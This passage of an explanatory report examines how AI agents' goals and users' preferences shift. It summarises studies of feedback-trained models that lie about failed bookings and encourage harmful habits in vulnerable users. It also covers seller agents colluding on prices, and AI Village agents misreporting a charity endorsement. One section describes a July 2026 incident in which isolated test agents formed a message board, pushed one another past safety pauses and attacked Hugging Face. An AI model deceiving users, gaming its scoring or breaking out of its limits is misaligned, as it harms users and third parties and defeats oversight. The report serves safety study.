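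Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would favor Diana's later preferences but Bob's earlier ones. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the numbers can match both judgments.

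They compare eight rules, including the three in the table. Of the other five, one uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, and another allows the system to act only in ways that leave that development unchanged. A third considers only the immediate reward, and a fourth relies on a state of mind that the designer considers the right one. The fifth permits only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule would never harm Bob, but it would also forbid the trainer to nudge Diana. In their examples, each of the eight rules either allows some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

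One objection to the table is that it adds up values from different states of mind. The 100 from Bob the conspiracy theorist may not be on the same scale as the −100 from Bob before he became one, just as a point for Ana may not equal a point for Ben. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which weakens the case for adding up his preferences at each step. But the objection doesn't provide another rule, and the system still has to do something. The problem also arises even though they assume the system already knows each version of the person's preferences, so better inference alone would not remove it.

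Ana's assistant could take the modest precaution of separating helping her decide from changing what she wants. She might say on Monday that she wants to keep lunch free, then agree on Thursday to give it up. Her agreement is weaker evidence of what she wants if the assistant had been pressing her than if she had new plans, and the assistant could remind her of what she said on Monday before acting.

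### Learning to influence users

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the user's preferences at each step. Training on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to following the preferences people have after being influenced, because they rate each answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

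In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback can do. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

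In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather. In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and they gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

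The researchers also tested what happens when only some users reward harmful answers. In the conversations about personal problems, they made as few as 2% of users respond well when the model encouraged habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely show this difference, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed.

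Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to discouraging the user from booking. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer.

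All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the scenarios so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. They concede that the advice scenario in particular is unrealistic. The results therefore don't show how often this happens with real users, but they do show that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in feedback through fairly simple training. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model had.

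The models mostly learned to get good ratings rather than to change what people want in the long run. This affects the remedy, because lying about a booking is easier to detect than talking a user out of a trip. A developer can remove the reward for the lie by checking whether the booking exists, the kind of hidden test Laidlaw and colleagues propose. But if Ana's assistant couldn't find a room and persuaded her to drop a workshop for that reason, her calendar would look the same as if she had changed her mind on her own.

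## Can new goals arise through learning and repeated interaction?

Ana's assistant might learn over several months to keep 13:00 free every day, even though nobody asked it to. It may do so because a free hour makes meetings easier to arrange, or it may have come to treat the free hour as a goal in itself. Her calendar looks the same in both cases until the free hour stops helping with scheduling.

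### A new means or a new end

An agent with a fixed goal keeps acquiring new instrumental goals as it learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a blog's subscribers and takes on the goal of writing an insightful post. If the agent keeps writing posts after they stop attracting subscribers, writing them may have become a terminal goal. An experimenter can test for this by breaking the link between posts and subscribers.

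*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play a maze game. The agent earned a reward for every chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, but collecting keys earned nothing. During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. It still moved through the maze competently, but it behaved as though keys were worth having in themselves.

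A simpler explanation is that the agent had never needed to learn when it had enough keys, because they had always been scarce. Langosco and colleagues describe only the agent's "behavioral objective", the reward function it appears to optimise, and don't try to establish what the agent really values.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal, such as reaching the end of the level, when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings more frequent rewards. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

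A reward function can also confuse means with ends from the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, adapted to Ana, her assistant waits for 98 steps on average, spends one step on tedious preparation worth −1 to her, and then holds a meeting worth 50. Each cycle averages 100 steps, so she gains (50 − 1)/100 = 0.49 per step. If the reward function wrongly gives the assistant 2 for preparing, completing the cycle earns it (50 + 2)/100 = 0.52 per step, but preparing forever earns it 2 per step. It therefore prepares forever, and Ana loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

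An agent that learns a reward function from people's choices can mistake means for ends, because people choose many things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a standard learning method mistakes the long-term value of a situation for its immediate reward. They prove that the results are disastrous in one example they analyse, and they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach the end only rarely but can repeat the means as often as it likes.

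### Competition creates new tasks

Other agents can give a learning agent new instrumental goals without changing its reward. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by comparing Go with a one-player version of the game. A lone player who has to surround as much territory as possible soon learns to put stones along the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, each player's progress creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of tasks, which the learners generate themselves, an autocurriculum.

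*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) is the classic demonstration. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point at each step when the seekers could see none of them and lost one otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Nobody earned anything for using the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

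| Stage | Team that adapts | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes |
| 3 | Seekers | Use a ramp to climb over the walls |
| 4 | Hiders | Lock the ramps where seekers can't use them |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock the boxes too before the seekers start |

The strategies were emergent, since the designers neither programmed nor rewarded them. But the designers did supply the objects, the ability to lock them, the physics and the reward. In the fifth stage, agents exploited a quirk of the simulation that let them move a box while standing on it. According to the paper, these six stages are probably about all that this environment allows.

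All the new goals in the table are instrumental. Hiders have a reason to lock a ramp only because seekers would otherwise use it. To check whether locking ramps had become an end in itself, an experimenter could put the trained hiders in a room without seekers, much as Langosco and colleagues gave their agent more keys than it needed.

Competition doesn't always keep producing new tasks. Leibo and colleagues point out that players in a game like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same three strategies forever. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy is likely to meet it again, so developers often train agents against many earlier versions of themselves. In games with few strategies, learning tends to settle at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Ana's and Ben's assistants might go through a short series of adaptations to each other.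 Hers learns to claim slots early, his learns to place tentative bookings everywhere, and hers learns to ignore tentative bookings. Each change is a sensible response to the other assistant, but none of them helps Ana and Ben meet.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Some researchers build autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), which set their own goals in order to learn a wide range of skills. Such an agent picks a goal, tries to reach it and rewards itself for succeeding.

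This is harder in a group, because some goals need two agents to pursue them at the same time. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) studied two agents in a room with six landmarks. Each agent could choose among 21 goals. Six required either agent to reach a particular landmark, and 15 required the pair to cover two particular landmarks. If both agents pick a joint goal at random, they have a 1 in 15 chance of picking the same one. Otherwise, if each pursues its own goal, at least one will fail.

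Their solution, the goal-coordination game, takes place before each training episode:

1. One agent, chosen at random, becomes the leader and picks a goal.
2. The leader sends a message, which at first has no meaning.
3. The other agent, the follower, chooses its own goal after reading the message.
4. Both act, and each receives a reward only for its own goal.

Each agent keeps a table of the average reward it has earned with each combination of goal and message. When it leads, it uses the table to choose a message for its goal, and when it follows, it uses the table to choose a goal for the message it receives. Neither agent can see the other's goal or reward, and neither earns anything just for choosing the same goal as the other. But if a message leads both to pursue the same joint goal and they achieve it, both become more likely to pair that message with that goal again.

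After training, the researchers assigned both agents the same goal and measured how well they did:

| How the agents chose goals during training | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.828 |
| Researchers imposed a shared goal half the time | 0.913 |
| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |
| Researchers always imposed a shared goal | 0.917 |

The game did almost as well as central control. It also shows that agents don't need to agree on every goal during training, since sharing half of them was nearly enough.

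Choosing goals independently could harm the agents' learning in two ways. They waste many episodes on incompatible goals, and they can't tell whether they failed because they acted badly or because success was impossible. To separate these effects, Nisioti and colleagues showed each agent the other's goal. The agents learned to recognise incompatible pairs but did no better in the test, so the main problem was probably the wasted practice. With only three landmarks, and therefore far fewer goals, independent choice matched the performance of central control.

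The agents sometimes did better by choosing different goals. If the leader was heading for only one landmark, the follower could choose a joint goal that included that landmark, go to the second one and earn the larger reward for joint goals. This was risky for the follower because it relied on the leader to reach the first landmark. Nisioti and colleagues compare the strategy to buying sauce after a housemate says they are buying pasta.

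An agent in this experiment pursues its chosen goal as an end for one episode, but the goal isn't new, because the researchers wrote the list of 21 goals it chooses from. The agents did create a code for talking about goals and a habit of aligning them, but both are means to individual reward. Autotelic agents can in principle also learn what counts as a goal, but Nisioti and colleagues leave this and the study of larger groups to future work.

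### Conventions in populations of language models

Language-model agents can also develop shared habits without further training, because each agent's record of past exchanges affects its next choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied repeated exchanges, whereas the conformity experiments described earlier looked at single ones.

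The experiment used the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each choose a name from the same list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The names were single letters, so none was better than another. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five rounds, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. The standard population had 24 agents and ten names, and all agents in a population ran on the same model.

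All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) converged on a single name, and all but the oldest did so by round 15. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some names won more often than others. One might expect this if each agent starts with a slight preference, but it also happened when the agents had none. With only the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third round, they chose it about 56% of the time. The preference came from how the model responded to certain histories:

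- If an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time.
- If it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q next only 45.1% of the time.

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would have treated them alike. Other agents then see M more often, so they are more likely to succeed with it, and the bias grows. A developer who tested only the model's first choice would have missed this bias.

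Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough. For the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%. This share depended on the model and on whether the population had settled on the name it tended to favour. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

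Agents could settle on habits that matter more than letters in the same way. If most office assistants came to treat 13:00 as the normal time for a meeting, Ana's assistant might start proposing it because the others usually accept. A company that controlled a few of those assistants might then be able to move everyone to a time that suited the company. It is hard to predict from these results how few assistants it would need to control.

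### A thousand agents in agreement

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on an experiment that gave agents even less reason to coordinate. The experiment comes from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which had just appeared in *Science Advances*.

Each agent in the experiment started with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z". One at a time, randomly selected agents saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. They had no memory and earned no points, and the prompt asked only which opinion they wanted to support.

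Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so *m* = 0.2. The next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 55% if β = 0.5 and 77% if β = 3. The majority therefore tends to shrink in the first case and grow in the second, and the change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1.

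Full agreement requires a stronger force (β) in a larger group. Even when all the others agree, an agent still disagrees with them with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2β</sup>. A group of *N* agents would therefore have about *N* × *e*<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters, which is less than one only if β is greater than ½ ln *N*. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, so De Marzo and colleagues estimated a maximum group size for each: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits.

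De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the roughly 200 relationships that a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is loose, because each agent saw a complete list of opinions and had no relationships to maintain. The agents also had nothing to lose by switching opinions. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient" but do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

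### Sellers that keep prices high

In the experiments above, it made no difference which option the agents settled on. In the pricing experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 study, however, customers clearly lost out. Three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit.

In Bertrand competition, sellers compete by setting prices. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, each sells 30 items and earns 150. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets every customer and earns 360, but only until the others respond. Repeated cuts push the price towards 10, where nobody earns anything. If the sellers expect to meet again, keeping the price at 15 is more profitable, because each earns 450 over three rounds.

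When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

The high price was a new instrumental goal, while each agent's assigned goal of making a profit stayed the same. The agents with a private channel agreed on the high price through negotiation. The evidence from agents without messages is weaker, because competing sellers may also match prices, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price. Copies of one model may also each calculate the same price. Elsewhere in the study, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for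 a code branch.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making one seller cut its price. If the others punished it and then returned to the high price, that would suggest they were protecting that price. Agents don't always benefit from making similar choices. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best together by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. When Anthropic's agents played this game, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards.

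### Choosing goals in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which language-model agents work together in public. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes 27 agents that run for eight hours a day. They have their own computers and memory files, and they share a group chat. Organisers usually give them a goal for one to three weeks, such as reducing global poverty. Every few weeks the agents instead choose individual goals, such as having philosophical conversations with people or building a bot to fetch NASA's picture of the day.

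The agents make these choices because the organisers ask them to, so even a free choice serves an instruction. Chin and colleagues describe a similar case in people, where a mathematician may set out to prove a theorem without yet knowing which one. The agent's training probably also strongly influences what it picks. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used their shared forum to divide up the possibilities, but many duplicated one another's projects and ran into similar problems.

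Goals in the Village also grow as agents discuss them. In one session, the agents were considering what to ask people to do in the physical world. One proposed a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the ones before it, but the project became too large and failed.

During a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI. They put more effort into making donations verifiable than into reaching donors. They could have come to treat verification as a goal in itself, but they may just have misjudged why people weren't donating. Their rules against contacting strangers also made outreach difficult. An experimenter could tell the agents that donors already trusted them and see whether they stopped working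 on verification, but nobody ran that test.

Memory can preserve a new instrumental goal even when the reason for it no longer holds or was never good. In the poverty project, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely declined, but the agents treated its reply as an endorsement and recorded in memory that all future messages should mention the endorsement. They eventually told people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

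Kozobarich presents the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment. It has no comparison group, and the published episodes are probably among the more striking ones, so they show that such things happen but not how often or why.

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, tried to remove goals by letting agents draw on a shared canvas with no score or target picture. Left unconstrained, 25 agents each made their own elaborate drawing rather than a common picture. Later versions limited how much the agents could describe or told them to predict accurately. The agents then began to imitate one another, and when they could see who predicted best, they gave those agents the most attention. These trials were small and preliminary, and they weren't entirely free of goals, since even the first version asked the agents to do something together and the later ones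 gave each agent something to maximise.

### Are conventions and collusion goals?

A pattern in agents' behaviour is a goal only if they choose their actions to produce it, so they should respond when something disrupts it.

By this test, using a particular name in the naming game is not a goal. When partners start using another name, the ordinary agents don't defend the old one, and they switch too once enough partners have switched. They pursue a match because it earns points, and the name is only their current means of getting one. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, agents don't earn points for agreeing. They tend to follow the majority, which produces agreement, but nothing shows that they would act to bring it about. A better experiment would let an agent give up something of value to win over the last dissenters.

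Explicit price-fixing comes much closer to a goal, because the agents stated the price they wanted, gave a reason for it and planned their own prices around it. Silent price-matching might be a goal or just a side effect of similar reasoning. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Cutting off private messages could stop an agreement that depends on them, but it can't stop copies of one model from independently reaching the same conclusion. Using different models or telling each agent that its principal wants it to compete might help with that.

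Even explicit collusion doesn't require a goal that belongs to the group. Each seller's assigned goal was to make a profit, which already explains why it sought high prices.

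## Can a group pursue a goal that none of its members was given?

Suppose the assistants that work for Ana, Ben and their colleague Carla are considering a weekly meeting for all three people. They agree to make the meeting their goal if it is both feasible and valuable, and then vote.

| | Feasible? | Valuable? | Should it be the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben's assistant | yes | no | no |
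| Carla's assistant | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The assistants adopt the goal if they vote on the two conditions and draw the conclusion from the results, but they reject it by two to one if they vote on the goal directly.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's judgments are complete and consistent if it must accept any consistent judgments the members might hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. The assistants can avoid contradicting themselves by voting only on the conditions, but then they have to accept a conclusion that most of them reject. In *Group Agency* (2011),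 List and Pettit argue that some groups that manage their attitudes this way are agents in their own right.

With a third condition, a group can adopt a goal that no member supports. Suppose the principals must also approve of the meeting. Ana's assistant doubts only that the meeting is feasible, Ben's doubts only that it is valuable, and Carla's doubts only that the principals would approve. Each condition passes two to one, so the group adopts the goal of holding the meeting, although all three assistants would vote against it.

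The group's goal still comes entirely from the assistants' judgments and the rule that combines them. The group acts on it only if the assistants accept the result and do their parts. But an observer who asked each assistant whether the meeting was a good idea would predict, wrongly, that they wouldn't arrange it.

### The July 2026 incident

Language-model agents seldom vote on their goals, and the best-documented case of a large group changing course involved no vote. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task of retrieving a hidden answer from a program by using one particular weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

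These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent had to use could not lead to the answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among them. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and wanted ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to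 one another.

The agents soon shared the aim of finding a general way to get a passing score on impossible tasks. Nobody had assigned this aim, and their instructions warned that an answer obtained by another route would fail. The agents believed the scoring would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Agents often kept working for days after finding an answer that would have passed.

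The agents then began to give one another subgoals. The agent that had posted the first message handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget for work. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could put it on hold or veto it.

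Some of the work required agents to risk their own tasks, since an experiment could ruin a volunteer's run. Recruiters therefore looked for agents with little budget left, and some told these agents that they had no score to lose. One agent agreed to volunteer, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay, but decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. METR could not confirm that it followed through. Other agents put their own tasks first. One had proposed a kind of experiment that others tried, but it dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing because it put the risk to its task at more than 10% and expected little benefit.

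The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scoring. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined. To find out why, METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the table shows the most relevant ones.

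| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access and resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% of agents as seeking information about the scoring and about 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' records.

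These labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, assigned them, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Such a bias would make the agents look more like a single group with a single purpose. The data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun the situation with one factor changed. Their work did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

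### Whose goal was it?

The simplest explanation is that each agent was still trying to pass its own test. Almost all the joiners wanted information about the scoring, which they could have used for their own tasks, and no model had solved most of the tasks under discussion. An agent that can't get this information alone has a reason to work with others, just as Ana's assistant has a reason to work with Ben's. On this view, the agents shared a goal only because it helped each of them with its own task.

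But self-interested agents would probably have helped one another less. METR found that agents usually shared their discoveries without any clear benefit to their own tasks and rarely asked for something in return. It noticed no free riders. The volunteers are even harder to explain by self-interest. Those that thought they had already failed lost little by volunteering, but they gained nothing for their own tasks either.

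Perhaps the agents treated their peers' messages as instructions. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, according to a passage of its report quoted by CyberScoop. An agent with this training might carry out an assignment from the message board as readily as one from a user. When one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, some reasoned that they should wait for permission. In another case, an agent recognised that it had no authority to harm real infrastructure and paused. A second agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists such messages among the causes of the incident because they led agents to deviate from their goals.

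Obedience can explain how a goal spreads from one agent to the next, but some agent must have had the goal first. It also can't fully explain why agents joined the attack, since the labels record an assignment or a division of labour for only 25 of the 100. Some agents followed the example of others. One recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That is closer to the conformity described earlier than to obedience.

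The remaining possibility is that the group itself had a goal. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks divided up one project, passed work to successors and accepted losses for the project's sake. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about what would help their own tasks and instead looked for whatever might be useful to the collective. One noted that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

The group was far from unified, however. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Activity had fallen sharply by July 13, after a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time. METR thinks something outside the agents' control ended those runs. Because so many agents stopped at once, the decline doesn't show whether the group's goal would have survived losing only its coordinators.

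Whether the agents had a group goal depends partly on what counts as one. "Find a general way to pass" explains their behavior much better than their assigned tasks do, and by that standard they had a group goal. List and Pettit's example sets a higher standard, because the group in it adopts something that most of its members reject. The evidence for that kind of goal is weak, since nearly all the joiners seem to have wanted the information themselves and so shared the group's aim. Self-interest, obedience, imitation and some willingness to help peers could together explain most of what the investigators saw.

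The agents' decision rules could still have produced goals that few of them supported. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Counting silence as consent can commit a group to a plan that most members would have opposed if they had read the message in time. The veto worked at least once, when an agent asked for consent to email a stranger for access to data and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Even so, both were taking part in a project that many of the agents knew was out of bounds.

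### When a group is less safe than its members

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had warned in 2025 of emergent agency, the possibility that combined agents develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual has. Anderson sees the July incident as an example of a wider problem, that a group doesn't necessarily share its members' safety properties. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. For example, suppose Ana tells her assistant to stop arranging a meeting, and it stops at once. If it has already shared its notes, Ben's assistant may take over the remaining work, so the project continues even though each assistant obeys its own principal.

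Anderson offers two overlapping descriptions of the incident. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. A developer could test for the first problem by checking how each agent responds to bad suggestions from its peers. In the second case, every agent might pass that test, and the developer would still have to watch what they do together. It is also harder to judge how much the group changed its members because agents mostly found the message board while looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually open to its influence.

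He also argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others. Within a group, goals that lead agents to seek influence may spread further. When developers try to shut such groups down, the most persistent ones are the most likely to survive.

Anderson acknowledges that the incident gives this argument mixed support. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, but the group kept to the modest goal of passing a test. OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board on July 6, and two days later agents were using new ones. A goal may have persisted from the earlier group, or the new agents may have arrived at the same solution independently, since they had similar training and similar tasks.

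A temporary goal can still be dangerous. Anderson points out that many theories of AI risk concern an agent that pursues the same hidden goal everywhere, whereas these agents seem to have acted as they did because of their circumstances. OpenAI later measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. If many copies encounter the same bad setting, they may all change their behavior at once.

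### Measuring which goal explains behaviour

The three explanations of the incident make different predictions, which researchers could test with a measure of how well a goal accounts for a set of choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one based on Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in an observer's predictions from assuming that an agent pursues a given goal, compared with guessing at random. In simple settings it is

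MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[Σ (ln P<sub>β</sub>(choice) − ln(1/*k*))]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, *k* is the number of options in each, and P<sub>β</sub> is the noisily rational model used in goal inference. The observer picks the best-fitting β, so an agent can score above zero even if it pursues the goal clumsily.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. If it always headed for the cheese, it would get the maximum score of 0.69.

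The definition lets an observer score many decisions together, and the decisions could come from different agents. However, MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on single agents in a small simulated grid. Suppose agents repeatedly choose whether to share a discovery. Sharing always helps the group. Half the time it also helps the agent's own task, and half the time it harms that task by the same amount. The table gives the score per decision for two kinds of agent.

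| How often the agent shares | Score for "help the group" | Score for "finish my task" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time in both cases | 0.19 | 0 |
| 80% when it helps the agent's task, 20% when it harms it | 0 | 0.19 |

The measure separates the two agents only because the observer saw both kinds of case. When sharing helps everybody, each agent shares 80% of the time and scores 0.19 for both goals. Most cooperation in the July incident could have served both the agent and the group, so the volunteers are especially important evidence.

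Looking only at cases where the agent has to give something up wouldn't be enough either. The standard score is the same whether an agent pursues a goal or works against it with equal consistency, so an agent that usually sacrifices its task would score 0.19 for finishing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version with a plus or minus sign that would fix this.

Scores also add up across agents. If ten agents of the first kind each make one decision, their combined score for helping the group is about 1.9. The total would be the same if each agent privately wanted to help the others and the group had no goal of its own. A high score would therefore show that the agents' assigned tasks poorly explain what they did, but it wouldn't show whether the goal that explains it better belongs to the group or to the individual agents.

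Impossible tasks cause a different problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, even if it works on the task for days. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar difficulty with a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. In the July incident, the measure could therefore make the agents look less devoted to their assigned tasks than they were. An observer could instead score how well the agents pursued a solution they believed possible, but would first have to find out what they believed.

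The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if agents' actions can affect their scores only through the information they collect, the agents will appear at least as goal-directed towards the information as towards the scores. Evidence that a group strongly pursues information therefore wouldn't show whether the group would stop pursuing it once it was no longer useful.

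To compute the score, an observer must be able to run different behaviours in the same environment, so nobody could compute it from the July records alone, and the calculation may be infeasible in a large environment. The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Any agent whose behaviour is completely predictable gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, while a group may strongly pursue something that nobody thought to measure. The score can also change when the agents move to a new situation, even if their behaviour rule stays the same.

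Rajcic and Søgaard think that groups make these problems much worse. In their example with two mice, one sees the other move away from the cheese and can't tell whether it has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. An observer who wants to score either mouse has to model what each expects of the other, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a particular model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They accept that comparing rival explanations of the same behaviour can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

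### Measuring coordination

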